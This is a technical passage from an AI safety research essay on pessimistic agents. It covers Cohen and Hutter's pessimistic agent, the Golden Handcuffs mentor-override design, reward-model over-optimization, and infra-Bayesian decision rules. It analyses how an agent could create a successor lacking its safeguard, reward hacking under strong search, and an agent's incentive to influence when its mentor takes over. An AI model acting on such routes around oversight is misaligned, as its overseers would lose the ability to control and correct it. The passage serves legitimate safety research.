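Doubts about familiar behavior fade. Ebtekar and Cohen's limit on mistaken forecasts of a negative next reward extends to rewards $s$ steps ahead. The probabilities that the agent mistakenly gives to a negative reward $s$ steps ahead, added up over its lifetime, have an expected total of at most $s\ln(1/w(\mu))$. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.001 and $s$ is 100, the total is at most 691, an average of less than 0.07 percent over the first million steps. However, confidence that *no* future reward will be negative can grow more slowly than any computable function. Discounting makes this tolerable, because a doubt about the distant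 future has little effect on the agent's next choice.

An agent also loses some protection each time its experience sets a precedent. In Golden Handcuffs, the stopping probabilities of all the moments in one history add up to less than 1, so the safety theorem can force a mentor to take over on fewer than $(L+1)/c$ steps, however long the agent runs. If $L$ is 1.1 billion and the constant $c$ is 1,000, that is about 1.1 million steps. The first occurrence of a simple event has a high stopping probability whenever it comes, so the protection does not expire on a schedule. But the number of simple events is limited, and a long-lived agent will have seen many of them.

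A trained ensemble has no fixed ratio of this kind. Whether its members disagree about lever B depends on how they generalize, so more data about lever A might make them all confident about B even though nobody has pulled it.

### Richer hypotheses

Suppose that after the 500 pulls the agent's model class grows to include ten new models. They all fit the data and predict that B is safe, but they differ about a third lever that nobody has touched. The prior has to give the new models some weight, which leaves less for the old ones.

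| | Old class | Ten new models | Ten new models, each with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Its twin | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Each new model | | 0.06 | 0.054 |
| Each new twin | | | 0.006 |
| Does an agent with $\beta=0.95$ keep a twin? | Yes | No | Yes |

In the middle column, the true model and the ten new ones have a total weight of 0.96, which is enough for $\beta=0.95$, so the agent drops the twin and pulls B. Its evidence about B and the relative weights of the true model and its twin have not changed. The agent is less cautious only because it now considers more hypotheses about something else. The designer would have to raise $\beta$ to at least 0.96 for the agent to keep the twin.

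The last column is more reassuring. Each new model has its own twin, and the twins still have a total weight of 0.10. The models the agent leaves out have a total weight below 0.05, so at least one twin must stay in the set. Any one twin makes pulling B worthless in the worst case, even if that twin is wrong about the third lever.

Cohen and Hutter's bound counts only the twin of the true model, but they note that the theorem holds for any class in which every model has a twin for each of the events in question. In such a class, a fixed $\beta$ can keep working even where their bound no longer guarantees anything, if the twins keep a large enough share of the total weight. The danger is greater when a designer or a training process has extended the class unevenly, adding detail about ordinary events but no new warnings.

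A richer class also makes new warnings possible. A class limited to computing time of order $t^3$ may have no twin for a disaster that takes longer to recognize. Raising the limit adds that twin, but also adds false alarms that can keep the mentor in charge longer.

### Stronger search

If the agent's set of models includes the true one, a plan's worst-case value over the set is never higher than its real value. Expanding the search from a thousand plans to a million then gives an equal or better guarantee. This argument requires the agent to compute the exact minimum over the set. A learned penalty is an estimate, and a stronger search is more likely to find plans for which the estimate is too low.

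Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured this for best-of-$N$ sampling. They adapted a method that researchers normally use for optimism, in which an agent trains a network to predict some fixed features of each state and earns a bonus wherever the prediction fails. Yu and colleagues trained a network to predict a reward model's internal activity on typical answers, and subtracted the prediction error from the reward:

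$$\hat r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2.$$

$T$ is the reward model's activity at one layer, and $P$ is the network's prediction of $T$. Unusual answers should have large prediction errors, so they lose the most reward.

The answers came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The researchers trained the predictor only on questions from GSM8K, but also tested it on MATH-500, a set of harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard, a mixture of reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best $N$, then at $N=512$.

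| Test | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, further search lowered accuracy by 7.7 points without the penalty and by 1.5 points with it. On BigBench-Hard, the penalty halved the loss, but accuracy still fell by 7.5 points. On both unfamiliar tests, using the penalty alone, which picks the most typical answer, did better than combining it with the reward model's scores. The scores seem to have hurt accuracy more than they helped on those tests, and the penalty was too weak to cancel their effect.

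The choice of features also mattered. Yu and colleagues reached 81.0 percent accuracy on GSM8K at $N=512$ by predicting the reward model's own features, but never more than 74.9 percent by predicting the output of a random network. They also proved that in a simplified linear setting, the penalty's advantage over ordinary best-of-$N$ grows at least on the order of $\sqrt{\log N}$. So a good penalty can become more useful as $N$ grows, but the proof needs strong assumptions about the predictor and the reward.

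Best-of-512 sampling moves only about 5.2 nats from the base policy, and reinforcement learning can go much further. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that over-optimization persists across training and sampling methods. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that varied evaluators can still share the errors that optimization exploits.

Aouad and colleagues compared reward models of different sizes but did not test pessimistic penalties. Yu and colleagues used a single generator in their main tests. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have made the optimized model larger while keeping the pessimistic method the same, so how model size affects these penalties remains unknown.

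### When no model is true

Except for the safety theorem for Golden Handcuffs, the guarantees for both idealized agents require the true world to be in the model class. This assumption becomes harder to defend as agents move into the open world, because that world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. If the assumption fails, a Bayesian agent still updates its beliefs, but it may become confident in a model that is badly wrong.

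One response is to use hypotheses that describe the environment only partially. A full world-model gives a probability for every observation, whereas a partial hypothesis might specify only that arm 2 gives a reward at least 40 percent of the time. This can be true even if the agent has no correct model of anything else. Mathematically, a partial hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, one for each way of filling in the missing details.

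The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a well-known foundation for decisions of this kind in 1989. They showed that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if choosing the option $a$ that achieves

$$\max_a\,\min_{P\in\mathcal{C}}\,\mathbb{E}_P[u(a)],$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is a set of probability distributions and $u$ is utility. This rule, maximin expected utility, accounts for the choices in Ellsberg's experiments that no single belief could explain. Cohen and Hutter's agent applies a similar rule to whole policies, with a set that changes as the evidence comes in.

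### Plans that the agent later reverses

Maximin has its own problem when an agent makes decisions in sequence. Suppose a box holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. The agent then picks one of two bets. The red bet pays 1 if the ball is red or yellow, and the black bet pays 1 if it is black or yellow.

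| | Worst case for the red bet | Worst case for the black bet |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After hearing "not yellow", by Bayes' rule | 1/3 | 0 |
| After hearing "not yellow", by the infra-Bayesian rule | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Before the draw, the agent plans to take the black bet, because exactly 60 balls are black or yellow. If it then hears that the ball is not yellow, it updates each distribution in its set by Bayes' rule. In the worst case, all the non-yellow balls are red and the black bet is worth 0. The red bet is worth at least 1/3, so the agent abandons its plan and switches to red. The choice matters only in this case, because both bets pay the same if the ball is yellow.

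An agent that foresaw this would give up almost 1/3 of a unit before the draw to make it impossible for itself to switch, because at that point it values the black bet at 2/3 but expects to end up with the red one, worth 1/3. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) treats such reversals as a failure of rationality and describes a more extreme form, in which the agent prefers one option now but will prefer the other whatever it learns.

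Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider found the condition that rules this out. The set of distributions must be "rectangular", which *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) explains as roughly meaning that the agent can build the set by freely combining the probabilities it considers possible at each stage. The agent considers it possible that the box has no yellow balls, and also that every ball that isn't yellow is red. A rectangular set must combine these, so it includes a box with 90 red balls, although the agent knows there are only 30. The black bet is then worth 0 from the start, so the agent takes the red bet and never changes its mind. This consistency requires ignoring the known number of red balls, and it lowers the agent's guarantee from 2/3 to 1/3.

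Not every decision needs this repair. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) gives an example in which the agent sees the outcome of a fair coin toss and then predicts a separate result. Under one hypothesis the result is always 0, and under the other it is always 1. The rectangular set adds hypotheses in which the result depends on the coin, but the agent's choices are consistent without them.

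Cohen and Hutter's agent can reverse its earlier plans because it calculates a new worst-case plan at every step and updates each of its models by Bayes' rule. Their theorems still hold because they describe the agent's actual behavior, including these reversals. But a more capable agent that predicted its own reversals might try to prevent them by altering itself.

### How infra-Bayesian updating keeps to the plan

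Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, changes the update instead of enlarging the set. Each element of the agent's set has a probability distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda$ and a constant $b$. It gives a plan with return $g$ the score $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[g]+b$, and the agent judges the plan by the lowest score in the set. After an observation, each element changes as follows:

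$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\longmapsto\;\bigl(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b+\lambda\,\mu((1-L)\,g)\bigr).$$

$L$ is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest. The first part keeps the probabilities of the histories that fit, without rescaling them individually. The second part takes the return the plan would have earned in the histories now ruled out and adds it to the constant. The agent then rescales the whole set together, which doesn't change how it ranks its options.

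In the box example, let $y$ be the probability of a yellow ball, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. After "not yellow", the constant is $y$, because either bet would have paid 1 on a yellow ball. The red bet scores $1/3+y$, which is 1/3 at worst. The black bet scores $(2/3-y)+y$, which is always 2/3, so the agent keeps to its plan. The black bet's score stays fixed because fewer black balls means more yellow ones, and the constant still counts the yellow ones after the observation. The agent has to remember what its plan would have earned in situations that can no longer arise.

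### An infra-Bayesian agent in small tests

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. It handles problems with a single state and a finite number of outcomes. The set of distributions may be infinite, but the program stores only its corners, because they are enough to find the lowest score.

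They first checked the program on four ordinary two-armed bandits. When its set had a single element, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one.

In another test, the agent knew only that arm 1 had a 30 to 70 percent chance of giving a reward and arm 2 a 40 to 80 percent chance. The probabilities could change at every step, even to the agent's disadvantage. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst, it averaged 0.3 less per pull than the better arm would have given, while an agent that always pulled arm 1 could average 0.5 less. However, the Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2.

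They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second, smaller prize alone. The agent chose correctly at every level of predictor accuracy. It already knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so this tested its decision rule, not its ability to learn.

The most informative test involved traps. One arm gave a reward 30 percent of the time and the other 70 percent, and the agents did not know which arm was which. In risky worlds, the arm that gave rewards more often could also give a reward of −1,000. The Bayesian agents had a prior probability for a risky world and chose arms greedily or by Thompson sampling. The infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worse of the two cases.

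| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | Infra-Bayesian | 4 percent | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99 percent | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99 percent | 4 percent | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99 percent | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1 percent | 65 percent | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99 percent | Thompson sampling, prior of 1 percent | 64.5 percent | 595.2 | 950.4 |
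| 1 percent | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1 percent | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1 percent | 1.5 percent | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. But in mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian. It pulled the worse arm almost every time, much as the pessimist in the two-arm example ignored arm B.

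This test does not show what happens when the truth lies outside the model class. The Bayesian agents' hypotheses included both safe and risky worlds, so their failures came from a bad prior. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret also grew in proportion to time. Aryal and colleagues leave large hypothesis classes, neural networks and decisions over several steps to future work. The tests therefore did not require the update's main advantage, keeping a plan consistent from one step to the next.

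### Successors without the safeguard

Ebtekar and Cohen admit that their agent might create a successor without the Golden Handcuffs, and that a mentor might be unable to stop it. They list preventing unsafe successors as future work.

The agent could even have a reason to leave the safeguard out of a successor. It ignores overrides when it plans, so its own safeguard doesn't lower the reward it forecasts. But a successor is part of the environment, so the agent would count the reward lost if the successor stopped to let a less skilled mentor act. Of two otherwise equal successors, it would tend to prefer the one without the safeguard.

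The safety theorem might still prevent this if creating a successor counts as an unprecedented event. But the theorem covers only events that a program can check, and no program can decide in general whether a piece of code will ever act as an unrestrained planner. A program can check simpler substitutes, such as "the agent has started a program that it wrote itself". If this takes 30 bits to describe and the constant $C$ is 10, an $L$ of about 1.1 trillion is enough to ensure that the agent never does it before a mentor does. This also rules out any successor that the agent would have to start in this way.

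But useful agents write and run programs all the time. Once mentors have done so often enough to set a precedent, the agent may do it too. The theorem then has to be applied to a narrower event, such as starting a program that makes long-term plans and never consults a mentor. If that event takes 60 bits to describe, the required $L$ rises to about $10^{21}$. If developers also use the agent to help build other agents, even the narrower event may acquire precedents, so the protection weakens as the agent does more of this work.

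Suppose precedent does allow the agent to start a successor. Pessimism about what the successor will do later can still deter the agent, but discounting weakens this effect. Imagine a successor that would earn 0.9 per step for 200 steps and then cause some other unprecedented event, which the agent would observe. The twin model for that event predicts no reward afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 200 steps account for 87 percent of the total weight, so the plan is worth 0.78 even under the twin model. If no other plausible model gives it a lower value, Cohen and Hutter's agent prefers this plan to the 0.60 it gets from lever A.

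Their theorem still holds, but its protection comes too late. Once the event is in the history, every plan has a worst-case value of 0, so a mentor takes over from the original agent while the successor keeps running. Golden Handcuffs gives more protection because the loss in its twin models is much larger. With $L=999$, the agent rejects the successor if it assigns the bad outcome a probability above about 0.22 percent. If the loss came immediately, 0.03 percent would be enough.

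### Whether the mentor stays safe

Both idealized designs depend on the mentor never causing a disaster. This is more plausible for a mentor who has been in charge throughout than for one who takes over in the middle of someone else's plan. Ebtekar and Cohen leave open how feasible it is.

Cohen and Hutter describe a related weakness in designs where a mentor watches an agent and intervenes. A disaster may be so complicated that a mentor would never cause it by accident when acting alone, and for the same reason the mentor may not recognize the steps that lead to it.

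This could affect their own agent. Suppose a chemical plant is safe as long as nobody opens a certain valve while the tank is hot. The mentor heats the tank in the evening and opens the valve in the morning, and has never needed to check the temperature. The agent finds that it can increase output by heating the tank overnight. Heating has a precedent, and the agent plans to keep the valve shut. In the morning it asks for help, and the mentor opens the valve as usual. The tank explodes, but the theorem still holds because the mentor caused the unprecedented event.

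The agent does not foresee this, because it evaluates its plan as if it will carry out every step itself. The Golden Handcuffs agent plans in the same way, and random rollouts hand control to the mentor at moments unrelated to what the agent is doing. With a discount factor of 0.99, about 3,500 rollouts begin in the first million steps. If one handover in 10,000 leads the mentor into a fatal mistake, the chance of at least one in that period is about 30 percent.

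Pessimism reduces the problem, because an agent that avoids simple unprecedented events will usually leave its mentor in a situation whose simple features are familiar. But the hot tank was familiar, and only its combination with the morning routine was new. A high enough $\beta$ or $L$ could keep the agent from being the first to leave the tank hot until morning, but more complicated combinations require more pessimism. A more capable agent is also likely to find more complicated plans, which are harder for a mentor to take over safely.

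Designers could let the agent take the mentor's likely actions into account. It would then treat heating the tank overnight as dangerous if the mentor might open the valve. But it would also predict that being overridden affects its reward, which gives it a reason to influence when the mentor takes over. Golden Handcuffs removes that incentive by ignoring overrides, but this also keeps the agent from preparing a safe handover.
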